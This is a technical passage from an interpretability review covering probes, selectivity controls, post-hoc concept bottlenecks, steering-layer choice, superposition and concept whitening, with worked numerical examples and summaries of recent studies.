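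Findings differ on whether training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly constant in Claude models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that unsupported details increased in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. They limited the increase by rewarding descriptions that distinguish between whole distributions of possible activations, not just their averages. Bazzani and Mossing instead had a language model reward true claims and penalize false ones. Using this reward briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but using it throughout made them vague.

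They also gave these autoencoders a version of the text-only test. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 question wordings, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. This is a better result than Li and colleagues' decoders achieved, but it isn't conclusive. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a stronger model could find the information there. The verbalizer was also trained on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have taught it to state things that Qwen3-8B normally leaves out. Training Qwen3-8B to write the same summaries from the text would be a useful control.

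The hardest test is predicting what the model would do with a different prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) collects claims that a specific prompt edit changes how often a behaviour occurs, such as that renaming a function's parameters affects whether the model makes a certain mistake. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if the change was at most 15. Bazzani and Mossing report that several methods that use activations, including natural language autoencoders, did no better on this test than a baseline that used only the transcript. In their own experiments, longer training and better inputs did not help the autoencoders detect whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other circumstances.

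## When a layer does not hold the concept

All the methods described so far can return a clear picture, direction or sentence for a concept that plays little part in the layer under study. There are three separate reasons for this, and they mislead different methods. Take the concept "striped" and a layer with only two activations:

- **Missing.** The activations are distributed in the same way for striped and plain images, so the rest of the network cannot tell them apart.
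- **Scattered.** Striped images produce (1, 0) or (0, 1), and plain ones produce (0, 0) or (1, 1), all equally often. The information is complete, because an image is striped whenever exactly one activation is 1. But no straight line separates the two groups, so a linear classifier gets at most three of the four cases right. Both groups also have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so subtracting one mean from the other gives no direction at all.
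- **Unused.** The second activation is 1 for striped images and 0 for plain ones, but the network computes its class scores from the first activation alone. A linear classifier finds the direction (0, 1) with perfect accuracy, yet a step along it changes no score.

The difficulty arises when examples of a concept lie in separate regions of activation space. A concept can involve many neurons without this difficulty, because one direction can add up any number of neurons. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) points out that concept activation vectors assume a single, easily separated region, but ordinary training does not ensure that one exists.

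| Problem | Methods that can mislead | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Decoders | The concept, filled in by the decoder |
| Missing | Concept activation vectors | A direction for something that accompanies the concept, such as a colour |
| Scattered | Concept activation vectors, linking networks | Low accuracy or an arbitrary direction, as if the concept were missing |
| Unused | Decoders, activation oracles, accurate linear classifiers | The concept, as if the network relied on it |

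TCAV handles the unused concept in this example correctly, because the gradient (1, 0) and the direction (0, 1) give a sensitivity of zero.

### Pale objects on blue

Chen and colleagues found a clear case of a missing concept. They applied concept whitening to a ResNet18 that recognizes scenes. This method retrains a network so that chosen axes of one layer line up with named concepts, which here included "airplane", "bed" and "person". They then looked at the ten images with the highest values on each axis.

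With layer 16 aligned, the top images on the "airplane" axis showed airplanes. With layer 2 aligned, they generally showed a white or grey object on a blue background. The layer-2 axis for beds picked out warm colours, and the one for people dark backgrounds with vertical streaks of light. A photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on the "airplane" axis than on the "bed" axis in early layers, and the order reversed in later ones.

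Even after retraining for the airplane concept, layer 2 captured only the typical colours of airplanes. This is better evidence that the layer lacks the concept than a poor result from an unchanged network would be. The exact description of the axis is less certain, because the top images often looked different when Chen and colleagues changed how they reduced each channel's grid to one number. The axes in deeper layers may also reflect more than airplanes. A photograph of a sunset ranked higher on the "airplane" axis in later layers, perhaps because the network uses the sky to detect airplanes.

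An analyst who used a concept activation vector to look for airplanes in layer 2 might not notice the problem. If 90% of the airplane pictures and 10% of the random pictures showed a pale object on blue, a classifier that responded only to colour would be right 90% of the time. Using pictures of kites and gulls against a blue sky as counterexamples would expose the problem.

A network can also lose a concept in its later layers. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet and, after every pass through the data, tested how well linear classifiers could recognize textures in each of the network's four blocks. Early and middle layers were more likely to learn textures than late ones. "Wave" was the easiest texture to recognize in the first block, the second easiest in the next, and 32nd in the last, while "lined" stayed near the top throughout. Because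 these are ranks, part of the fall may be due to other textures becoming easier to recognize.

They follow the usual rule that a network has not adequately learned a concept if a linear classifier cannot separate it from random images. The scattered example shows that this rule can be wrong. Separating the training images doesn't prove that the network has learned the concept either, because in a space as large as that of ResNet50's last grid, a flat boundary can almost always separate 60 pictures from 60 others, however they are labeled. Only accuracy on new images is evidence that the network has learned the concept.

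### Concepts that a single direction cannot read

An analyst can tell a scattered concept from a missing one by comparing a linear classifier with a more flexible one. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) makes a similar comparison in language models, using two measures. One, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations and checks whether the highest-scoring word is correct. The other does the same after a small trained neural network has corrected the activations. Billa considers the concept missing if both measures are low. If only the logit lens is low, the concept is present in a form that the output step cannot use directly.

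For prompts such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,", the corrected activations of Gemma-2-2B gave the right word more than 90% of the time at layer 5, while the logit lens was never right before layer 18. Billa interprets such gaps as a sign of nonlinear encoding, but the logit lens applies only one fixed linear map, and a different direction might recover the same information at layer 5.

The results for capital cities raise another doubt. At the best layer, the logit lens named the right country for 28% of the prompts, and the small network named it for all of them. Gemma answered only 60% of the prompts correctly. Either Gemma's activations contained many answers that it did not output, or the small network had learned which capital belongs to which country.

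### Selectivity

Any classifier trained on activations, known as a probe, can have this problem. To measure it, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, train a second probe on random labels. Their real task was to name the part of speech of each word in a sentence. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one random label, which it kept wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them word by word. The probe's selectivity is

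selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a probe has to recognize stripes in new photographs of 100 zoo animals, half of which are striped. In the control task, a coin toss decides each animal's label. An early layer contains enough detail for the probe to recognize the individual animal in 90% of the photographs, but with a late layer it can do so in only 20%. If the probe guesses in all other cases, its accuracy on the control task is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 for the early layer and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60 for the late one.

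| Layer | Accuracy for stripes | Accuracy for random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Late | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The early layer has higher accuracy, but memorizing which animals are striped would be enough to reach 0.95. The late layer's 0.93 is much harder to explain this way.

Hewitt and Liang found the same reversal in ELMo, an older language model. A linear probe identified the part of speech correctly for 97.2% of words from the first layer and 96.6% from the second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 points, compared with 26.0 on the first). The type of probe affected selectivity even more. On the first layer, a small neural network reached 97.3% accuracy, barely more than the linear probe, but it also learned 92.8% of the random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

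*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes low selectivity to mean that we cannot tell what the probe used. This does not show that the concept is missing. The early layer in the example may represent stripes very well, and testing the probe on animals that were not in its training data would settle the question.

High selectivity can also have more than one explanation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the activations came from a model with random constants. The control score therefore depends on both the activations and the probe. A layer can gain selectivity by losing the details that identify each word or animal, even if it represents the concept no better than before. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike real language. For example, "love" can be a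 noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so pure memorization is the best strategy.

Random labels are most informative when they leave a suspected shortcut intact. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict success from the activations of two language models. The probes could have scored well using only an activation's position in the text, so the control shuffled labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 probes outperformed their controls, by an average AUC difference of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other.

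### Random directions with good accuracy

Concept bottleneck models may still need such controls, even though they classify images using only concept scores. A post-hoc version keeps a trained network fixed, computes a score for each concept from the network's activations, usually with one direction per concept, and trains a new classifier on the scores. High accuracy in the new classifier does not necessarily mean that the scores represent the concepts.

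Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concept directions with random ones. As they added more random directions, accuracy approached the original network's. On CIFAR-100 and three other datasets, directions for real concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random ones.

This happens because the activations can be recovered from enough random scores. Suppose a layer outputs (3, 1), and the random directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The scores are 2.6 and 1.8. The new classifier can recover the first activation as 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 3 and the second as 0.8 × 2.6 − 0.6 × 1.8 = 1. It can then do whatever the original network did, even if someone has labelled the two scores "striped" and "hooved". If the activations vary in only m independent directions, m random scores are generally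 enough, however many neurons the layer has.

The researchers used artificial pictures of single objects with a known shape, colour and texture to measure what the scores represent. They compared the trained classifier with a fixed rule, which cannot learn to compensate for wrong scores. The rule derives the class from the concepts; for example, "red", "striped" and "square" together give one of 36 classes.

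| How the concept directions were learned | Accuracy of concept scores | Trained classifier | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures from the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Very different pictures, such as abstract patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Task pictures, true labels with 25% random noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Task pictures, labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Task pictures, labels from DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
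| Task pictures, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained classifier is almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy can't be used to judge the concepts. With Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text descriptions, accuracy is 0.85 for individual concepts but only 0.04 for the rule, close to guessing (0.03). It rarely recognized the concepts in these simple drawings. Most concepts are absent from most pictures, so a score that usually indicates "absent" can be right most of the time and still be useless for finding the class.

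The first row shows that the layer represents the concepts well, so the failures in the other rows come from the pictures or labels used to find the directions. An analyst should rule out this cause before concluding that a layer does not hold a concept.

Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues propose three measures for detecting such failures:

1. To compare the pictures used to learn the concepts with those of the task, they train a classifier to tell the two sets apart from their activations. If its error rate is ε, the divergence is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the sets are indistinguishable and 2 when the classifier is always right.
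2. They measure how often automatically generated concept labels are wrong.
3. They measure how strongly the errors in these labels correlate with the activations. Random errors tend to cancel out in training, but labelling every picture of water as "boat" shifts the direction.

The divergence is the most useful of the three measures. It correlated above 0.9 with the actual loss of accuracy, and it needs no concept labels for the task. The other two need true labels for at least a sample. The correlation measure also works poorly by itself. It ranks Grounding DINO as the best source of labels (0.142, versus 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), although Grounding DINO did by far the worst with the fixed rule.

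### Contributions to the output

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, stress that even a perfectly accurate probe does not show that a network uses the concept. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that we cannot test whether the information is necessary by removing one direction, such as the probe's, from the activations and checking whether the output changes. If a layer records the concept twice and the direction covers only one copy, the network can continue to use the other.

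*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) starts from the output instead. Its method, CODEC, calculates how much each channel contributes to the score of the class the network favours. In the simplest version, a channel's contribution is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the score. If three channels have activations of 5, 2 and 4 and gradients of 0, 3 and −1, their contributions are 0, 6 and −4. The first channel is the most active but has no effect, and the third lowers the score. The main results use Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps so that the contributions add up to the class score.

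Applying CODEC to ResNet-50 and 50,000 photographs showed that, in every layer examined, fewer channels mattered for the output than the activations alone would suggest. The contributions became more concentrated with depth. In early layers, channels with strong positive effects at some positions in the image also tended to have strong negative effects at others. This link weakened in later layers, where channels increasingly had only positive or only negative effects.

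A sparse autoencoder then found groups of channels that contribute together. These groups matched the ImageNet classes better than groups found from activations, especially in middle layers. Melander and colleagues removed channels to test whether the network depends on them. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best-matching groups, greatly reduced the network's accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only those channels, the network could recognize black widows and little else. Across classes, they had to remove fewer channels than when they selected channels by activation.

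This is good evidence that the groups drive the output. CODEC helps identify unused concepts because it gives a value of zero to a channel that is active but contributes nothing. It does not help an analyst decide whether a concept is missing or scattered. The groups have no names, and matching them with classes does not show which visible property each one represents. Removing the selected channels was less effective in a vision transformer than in ResNet-50.

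### Choosing a layer

Many analysts start with a default layer. Post-hoc concept bottlenecks usually use the penultimate layer, which is close to the decision, but the results for textures suggest that it is a poor place to look for "wave". For language models, Billa describes the middle layer as the standard choice for steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the output.

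The middle layer worked for a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request, but it failed when Billa tried to change the answer "London" to "Paris" in the models Gemma-2-2B and OLMo-2-1B. The same kind of direction worked in the layer chosen using the logit lens. For four of five kinds of prompt, choosing the layer with the best logit-lens accuracy worked as well or nearly as well as trying every layer.

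Another approach is to choose the layers in which a linear classifier separates the concept best. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses every layer in which the direction's F1 score exceeds 0.7. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the three layers with the largest gains in accuracy over the previous layer, a choice it calls a heuristic.

Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026), in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, use separability to find which layers of a diffusion model determine details that the prompt leaves open, such as the person's gender in "a photo of a person". They generate many pictures from the prompt, label them with a separate classifier, and train a linear probe on each layer's activations to predict the label. They then steer the model in the layers with the most accurate probes, using the probes' directions.

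Probes were more accurate after self-attention layers, which pass information between parts of the picture, than after cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt. Steering also worked better after self-attention layers. The original model's imbalance, measured as the distance from the desired shares of men and women, was 0.564, which corresponds to a split of about 90 to 10 if the goal is equal shares. Steering after cross-attention reduced it to 0.365 (about 76 to 24), and steering after self-attention in the same blocks reduced it to 0.085 (about 56 to 44).

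They also compared sets of layers in SDXL, a larger model with 70 self-attention layers. The prompt asked for a photo of the US president, and the aim was to steer 100 pictures towards Barack Obama:

| Layers steered | Successful changes | Similarity to the original picture |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the most accurate probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 random ones | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

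The selected layers clearly beat random ones, but random layers still worked half the time, so the decision is not confined to those 20. The random layers' similarity was higher partly because they changed fewer pictures. Comparing the two at equal success rates would show more clearly how much the selection protects the rest of the image.

In other studies, separability predicted the best layer for steering in some cases but not in others. In *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026), the layers with the best separation matched the best layers for steering in all four language models. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compares probe accuracy with the benefit of steering across the layers of speech models. For speakers' age in HuBERT, the rank correlation was 0.64, and the best layers for probing and steering were adjacent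 (13 and 12). For speakers' sex or gender in Whisper, the correlation was 0.004, and the best layers were 9 for probing and 23 for steering. These studies differ too much to give a general success rate, but an analyst cannot assume that the layer where a concept is easiest to read is also the one where steering works best.

Intervening tests influence more directly, but a failed intervention can also mislead. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a language model at a single layer where probes performed close to their best did not change its behaviour. Probes on later layers showed that the change took effect at first but disappeared within a few layers. When the intervention covered a range of layers, the effect lasted to the output. An analyst who tried only the single layer could have wrongly concluded that the model did not use the concept.

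## When one direction mixes unrelated concepts

A direction that is easy to find and changes a network's output can still be a mixed direction, along which two or more unrelated concepts change together. The GANSpace direction that both rotated heads and changed gender is an example. Chen and colleagues argue that ordinary training does not prevent this. A network trained to recognize scenes only has to identify them correctly, and it can do that however the concepts are arranged in its activation space.

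### Off-centre and stretched activations

They consider methods that represent a concept by a vector from the origin towards its examples. In two situations, these vectors point in almost the same direction even for unrelated concepts.

In the first, all the activations lie far from the origin. Suppose a layer has two activations, and pictures of airplanes centre on (10, 1) and pictures of beds on (10, −1). The cosine similarity of the two centres is

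(10 · 10 − 1 · 1) / (√101 · √101) = 99 / 101 ≈ 0.98

A step towards airplanes is then almost the same as a step towards beds, because both mainly raise the first activation, which has the same value for both concepts. If the layer receives equal numbers of airplanes and beds, the mean activation is (10, 0). Subtracting this mean moves the centres to (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their similarity drops to −1.

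Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this case is fairly easy to fix. Directions computed as the difference between two means avoid it, because any shift common to both means cancels out.

In the second situation, the activations are centred but form a long, narrow cloud. Suppose both activations have mean zero and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9, and that airplanes centre on (1, 0.8) and beds on (0.8, 1). The cosine similarity between these two vectors is 1.6 / 1.64, again about 0.98, but centring no longer helps because the means are already zero. If the score for "airfield" depends only on the first activation, its gradient is (1, 0), and its sensitivity is 0.78 along the airplane vector and 0.62 along the bed vector. TCAV counts only the signs of these sensitivities, so beds would count as evidence for an airfield just as airplanes do.

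Whitening makes the cloud round. The variance is 1.9 along the cloud's long diagonal and 0.1 along the short one, so whitening divides each centre's coordinates along these diagonals by √1.9 ≈ 1.38 and √0.1 ≈ 0.32:

| Concept | Centre | Along the long and short diagonals | After whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes | (1, 0.8) | (1.27, 0.14) | (0.92, 0.45) |
| Beds | (0.8, 1) | (1.27, −0.14) | (0.92, −0.45) |

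Whitening lowers the similarity from 0.98 to 0.62 and widens the angle between the centres from 13 to 52 degrees. This helps, but it does not make the concepts perpendicular, because whitening depends only on the cloud as a whole, not on which pictures show which concept.

A linear classifier can also account for the stretching. If each concept's pictures spread out in the same way as the whole cloud, the best classifiers for telling airplanes and beds from random pictures point along (0.94, −0.34) and (−0.34, 0.94) respectively, with a similarity of −0.63. These directions do not overlap as the centres do, but steps along them quickly leave the narrow cloud where real activations lie. The geometric argument is therefore strongest against directions computed from mean activations.

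### More concepts than dimensions

A second cause of mixing is a shortage of dimensions. A space with m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so if a layer represents more than m concepts as directions, some of those directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with three concepts whose directions are 120 degrees apart in two dimensions. The directions could be (1, 0) for snow, (−0.5, 0.87) for wheels and (−0.5, −0.87) for stripes. The layer adds up the directions of the concepts in the picture. To read a concept, the next layer takes the dot product of this sum with the concept's direction and sets negative results to zero.

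| Concepts in the picture | Activations | Dot products (snow, wheels, stripes) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Snow and wheels | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The layer works perfectly when only one concept is present, but it cannot distinguish a picture with snow, wheels and stripes from a picture with none of them. The snow direction is mixed because a step along it also lowers the dot products for wheels and stripes.

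Such overlap can still be worthwhile if the concepts are rare. Suppose a layer has a single activation, which snow raises by 1 and wheels lower by 1, and each concept occurs independently with probability p. The next layer is wrong only when both occur, because they cancel out, so the expected squared error over the two concepts is 2p². If the layer represented only snow and the next layer always output 0 for wheels, the expected error would be p. With p = 0.1, sharing the activation gives an error of 0.02 instead of 0.1.

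Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can find such solutions. They trained small networks to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. When all five features were usually present, the networks represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they represented four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they represented all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Networks without the step that sets negative values to zero never represented more than two features.

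Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of these results carry over to real networks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Neurons that respond to several concepts do not prove superposition. If two concepts have perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, every neuron responds to both concepts, but each direction still represents only one. Shi and colleagues also describe networks that had enough neurons for every concept, but where one neuron still came to represent several because of the random values at the start of training.

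Superposition also does not force strong overlaps in a wide layer. With n concepts in m dimensions, the largest overlap between two directions of length one is at least

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

This gives 0.5 for three concepts in two dimensions, but only 0.04 for 10,000 concepts in 512 dimensions. But small overlaps can add up. If a picture contains 100 other concepts whose overlaps with the snow direction are about 0.04 in size and random in sign, they typically change the snow reading by about √100 × 0.04 = 0.4.

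Overlap between directions can help a network. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained an autoencoder to compress lists of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage. Words that often occur together formed clusters with similar directions, and the months formed a circle. This overlap let "December" help the decoder recover "Christmas". The clusters were clear when the code had 200 numbers and weaker when it had 800, but penalizing large weights during training restored them at 800. Analysts should therefore check whether two concepts are related in the data before treating overlap between their directions as a defect.

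### Concept whitening

Chen and colleagues' remedy is concept whitening, which they also used to look for airplanes in early layers. In the chosen layer, it replaces batch normalization, a standard step that centres and rescales each channel but leaves the channels correlated. The new step has three parts:

1. It subtracts the mean activation μ.
2. It multiplies the result by a matrix W that removes all correlations and gives every axis a variance of 1. This requires WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations.
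3. It rotates the result with a matrix Q, whose first columns q₁, q₂, … are the axes for the chosen concepts.

The rest of the network, h, receives these rotated values, so the classifier becomes

f(x) = h(QᵀW(L(x) − μ))

The rotation does not undo the whitening, since a round cloud stays round when it turns. Chen and colleagues choose Q to maximize

Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) Σₓ qⱼ · W(L(x) − μ), subject to QᵀQ = I

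where the inner sum covers the nⱼ example pictures of concept j. The objective is high when each concept's pictures have large values on their own axis. The constraint gives every axis a length of one and keeps the axes perpendicular. Without it, the vectors could grow without limit, and two concepts could share an axis.

Training alternates between two tasks. The network learns to classify as usual while Q stays fixed. After every 20 batches of pictures, the method updates only Q, using the concept pictures. Chen and colleagues start from an already trained network, so one more pass through the data is usually enough.

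The concept pictures therefore adjust only the rotation, not the earlier layers. In the stretched example, the best rotation moves airplanes to (0.97, 0.34) and beds to (0.34, 0.97), but their similarity stays at 0.62 because a rotation cannot change the angle between them. Only the ordinary classification training can separate them further. For the same reason, the pale objects on the "airplane" axis of layer 2 show what that layer had learned from classifying scenes rather than what it could have learned from pictures of airplanes.

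The method also does not remove superposition. In the example with snow, wheels and stripes, suppose each occurs alone and equally often. The activations are then already centred and uncorrelated, so whitening only rescales them, and two perpendicular axes cannot separate three directions. In practice, analysts choose far fewer concepts than there are axes. Layer 16 of ResNet18 has 512 axes, more than enough for seven named concepts, but unnamed concepts may still overlap with the seven axes used.

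### Separation and accuracy

To measure how well the method separates concepts, Chen and colleagues applied it to layer 16 of a ResNet18, using seven concepts. The network classified scenes from Places365, and the concept pictures were objects cropped from MS-COCO photographs. For each pair of concepts, they divided the average cosine similarity between pictures of the two concepts by the geometric mean of the similarities within each concept. A ratio of 1 means pictures of different concepts are as similar as pictures of the same one.

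| Network | Similarity between concepts | Ratio of between to within |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Standard, also trained to classify the concepts in this layer | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| With concept whitening | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The second row shows that a layer can learn to tell concepts apart without giving them perpendicular directions. The third row shows a clear improvement, but a smaller one than the 0.05 implies. Dividing 0.05 by 0.35 suggests that two pictures of the same concept had a similarity of only about 0.14 after whitening, compared with about 0.79 in the standard network. The ratio is the better measure because whitening spreads out all the pictures, including those of the same concept.

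The rotation probably contributed little to these figures, since it does not change the angles between activation vectors. The figures are therefore good evidence for whitening, but not for the alignment of each axis with its concept. The choice of pictures may also explain some of the 0.74. All the concept pictures were cropped objects, while the network had trained on whole scenes, and anything that cropped pictures have in common would make the activations for different concepts more similar.

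The cost in accuracy was small. The table gives the share of Places365 pictures that each network classified correctly, averaged over different layers for the whitening module and several random sets of three concepts:

| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6% | 53.3% |
| ResNet18 | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| ResNet50 | 54.7% | 54.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3% | 55.5% |

All the differences are within one percentage point. For ResNet18, accuracy was lowest with the module at layer 16 (53.5%), where the axes matched their concepts best. Increasing the number of concepts from three to nine reduced accuracy by less than half a point.

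To test the alignment, Chen and colleagues measured how reliably pictures of a concept had higher values on its axis than pictures of 79 other kinds of object. At layer 16, the AUC was 0.99 for airplanes, 0.97 for people and 0.91 for beds. These results were generally better than those of concept activation vectors from ordinary networks, but the comparison was not quite fair. Chen and colleagues trained the concept activation vectors to distinguish cropped objects from whole scenes, then tested them on distinguishing one kind of cropped object from another. A vector that partly detected cropping would do badly on this test even if the layer represented airplanes well. Training the vectors with other cropped objects as counterexamples would have made the comparison fairer.

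### Labels, retraining and correlated concepts

Concept whitening needs labelled examples of every concept. They can come from a different dataset from the one used for the main task, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) also notes, but someone has to decide in advance which concepts to label. Chen and colleagues' own study of skin lesions suggests that this choice can miss an important concept. They gave axes to two concepts, "younger than 20" and "at least 10 mm", in a network that recognizes malignant lesions. To measure how much the network relied on an axis, they shuffled its values among the pictures and recorded how much the loss rose. Shuffling the age axis made almost no difference, and the size axis mattered more than roughly three quarters of the others. The most important axis had no label. Judging by the pictures that activated it most, it seemed to respond to the borders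 of lesions, which doctors also use to detect melanoma, but this couldn't be checked because the dataset had no labels for irregular borders.

The unlabelled axis was a useful lead, so not every discovery requires labels, but naming an axis and testing the name still require them. *Concept-Attention Whitening for Interpretable Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2024) reduces the labelling work by aligning the concepts with weak supervision, which relies on less precise labels.

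A more basic objection is that the method explains a retrained network, not the original. Even if the two are similarly accurate, they may rely on different features. A hospital that wants to know why the network it used last year made a certain diagnosis cannot find out by examining a whitened replacement. It would need a method that leaves the network unchanged. The objection has much less force for someone who is free to choose which network to use, because the explanation then applies to the network in use.

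Chen and colleagues themselves suggest that removing all correlations may be too strict, because concepts such as "airplane" and "sky" often occur together. If one axis tracked airplanes perfectly and another tracked sky perfectly, the two axes would be correlated, which whitening does not allow. At least one axis must therefore be inaccurate. If the true concepts have a correlation of ρ, the best equal compromise is for each axis to have a correlation of

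(√(1 + ρ) + √(1 − ρ)) / 2

with its own concept. This is 0.95 for ρ = 0.6 and 0.85 for ρ = 0.9, so the loss is modest unless two concepts nearly always occur together. It grows when many related concepts each need an axis.

As a solution, Chen and colleagues propose grouping related concepts and removing correlations only between the groups. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) takes a related approach that preserves the relationships between general concepts and more specific ones. Researchers still use the original method in other fields. For example, *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) applies it to networks that classify crystals.

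### Are the whitened axes pure?

A pure axis represents only its own concept and does not distinguish among the others. Chen and colleagues' tests do not fully establish that an axis is pure. An AUC of 0.99 for the airplane axis shows that airplanes almost always rank above other objects, but the axis might also rank beds above boats.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) looked for such extra information. They trained a small network with eight channels to decide whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4. They aligned one axis with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left the other six free. Most training runs achieved a high AUC for only one of the two concepts, so they examined a run in which both exceeded 0.9. That run passed all three of the original checks, since the axes were less correlated than in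 an ordinary network, the AUCs were higher and the concepts were less similar.

They then trained a new network to recognize a digit from the output of just one axis. From any of the eight axes, it could predict whether the digit was a 1, a 2 or a 3 with over 95% accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues give two reasons why the original checks missed this.

For the AUC test, Chen and colleagues reduce each axis's grid of numbers to a single number by taking the maximum in each small area and averaging the results. The pattern in the grid may still contain the shape of the whole digit.

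The second reason is that uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. Suppose the first axis has the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the second is 1 when the first is 0 and −0.5 otherwise. Their correlation is zero, but the first value determines the second.

This is strong evidence that the grids were not pure, but it is less clear how much the extra information affected the network's decisions. In this network, the layers after the whitening module reduced each grid to a single number before the final classification, so they could not use most of the patterns that the new network had found. The leak would matter more if the module were in an earlier layer, followed by more convolutions. Running the same test on the channels of an ordinary network would show whether whitening at least reduced the leak.

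Mahinpei and colleagues also found that the last layer's weights can be misleading about the final decision. The layer gave the axis for 1 a weight of 0.874 and the axis for 2 only 0.056, although both digits matter equally for the task. An analyst would wrongly conclude that the network's decision hardly depends on whether the digit is a 2. The network presumably got this information from other axes.

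Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, developed a test that allows for correlated concepts. They train small networks to predict every concept j from the representation of every concept i and record the AUC. They then do the same with the true labels of concept i. If the labels for "airplane" already predict "sky" well, the "airplane" axis may do so too without any penalty. For k concepts, their oracle impurity score is

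(2 / k) · √(sum of the squared differences between the two sets of AUCs)

For example, if two concepts are independent, each concept's labels predict themselves with an AUC of 1 and the other concept's labels with an AUC of 0.5. If the learned representations also predict their own concept with an AUC of 1, but predict the other concept with AUCs of 0.8 and 0.7, the score is √(0.3² + 0.2²) = 0.36. The score ranges from 0 for a perfect representation to 1.

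The impurity score was tested on artificial data with five concepts. In the pure version, a concept's value was a random number between 0.95 and 1 if the concept was present and between 0 and 0.05 if absent. In the impure version, the exact position within these ranges encoded which of the other four concepts were present. The impurity score was 0.05 for the pure version and 0.23 for the impure one, while several established measures barely changed. An AUC test like Chen and colleagues' would give both versions a perfect score, because values for present concepts are always higher than values for absent ones.

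Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues then compared several methods on simple artificial images. The full grids from concept whitening were less pure than the single-number summaries, which agrees with Mahinpei and colleagues' first reason. But even the summaries were no purer than representations learned without concept labels, and were sometimes less pure. Concept bottleneck models, which train the network directly to predict each concept, did best. Concept whitening may do worse because its labels affect only the rotation.

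These results are clearer evidence against the purity of whitened axes than the digit experiment, because they do not depend on patterns in a grid. However, the score also rises when a representation predicts its own concept badly, so a high value can mean that an axis has failed to capture its concept, rather than that it contains others. The individual AUCs would distinguish the two cases.

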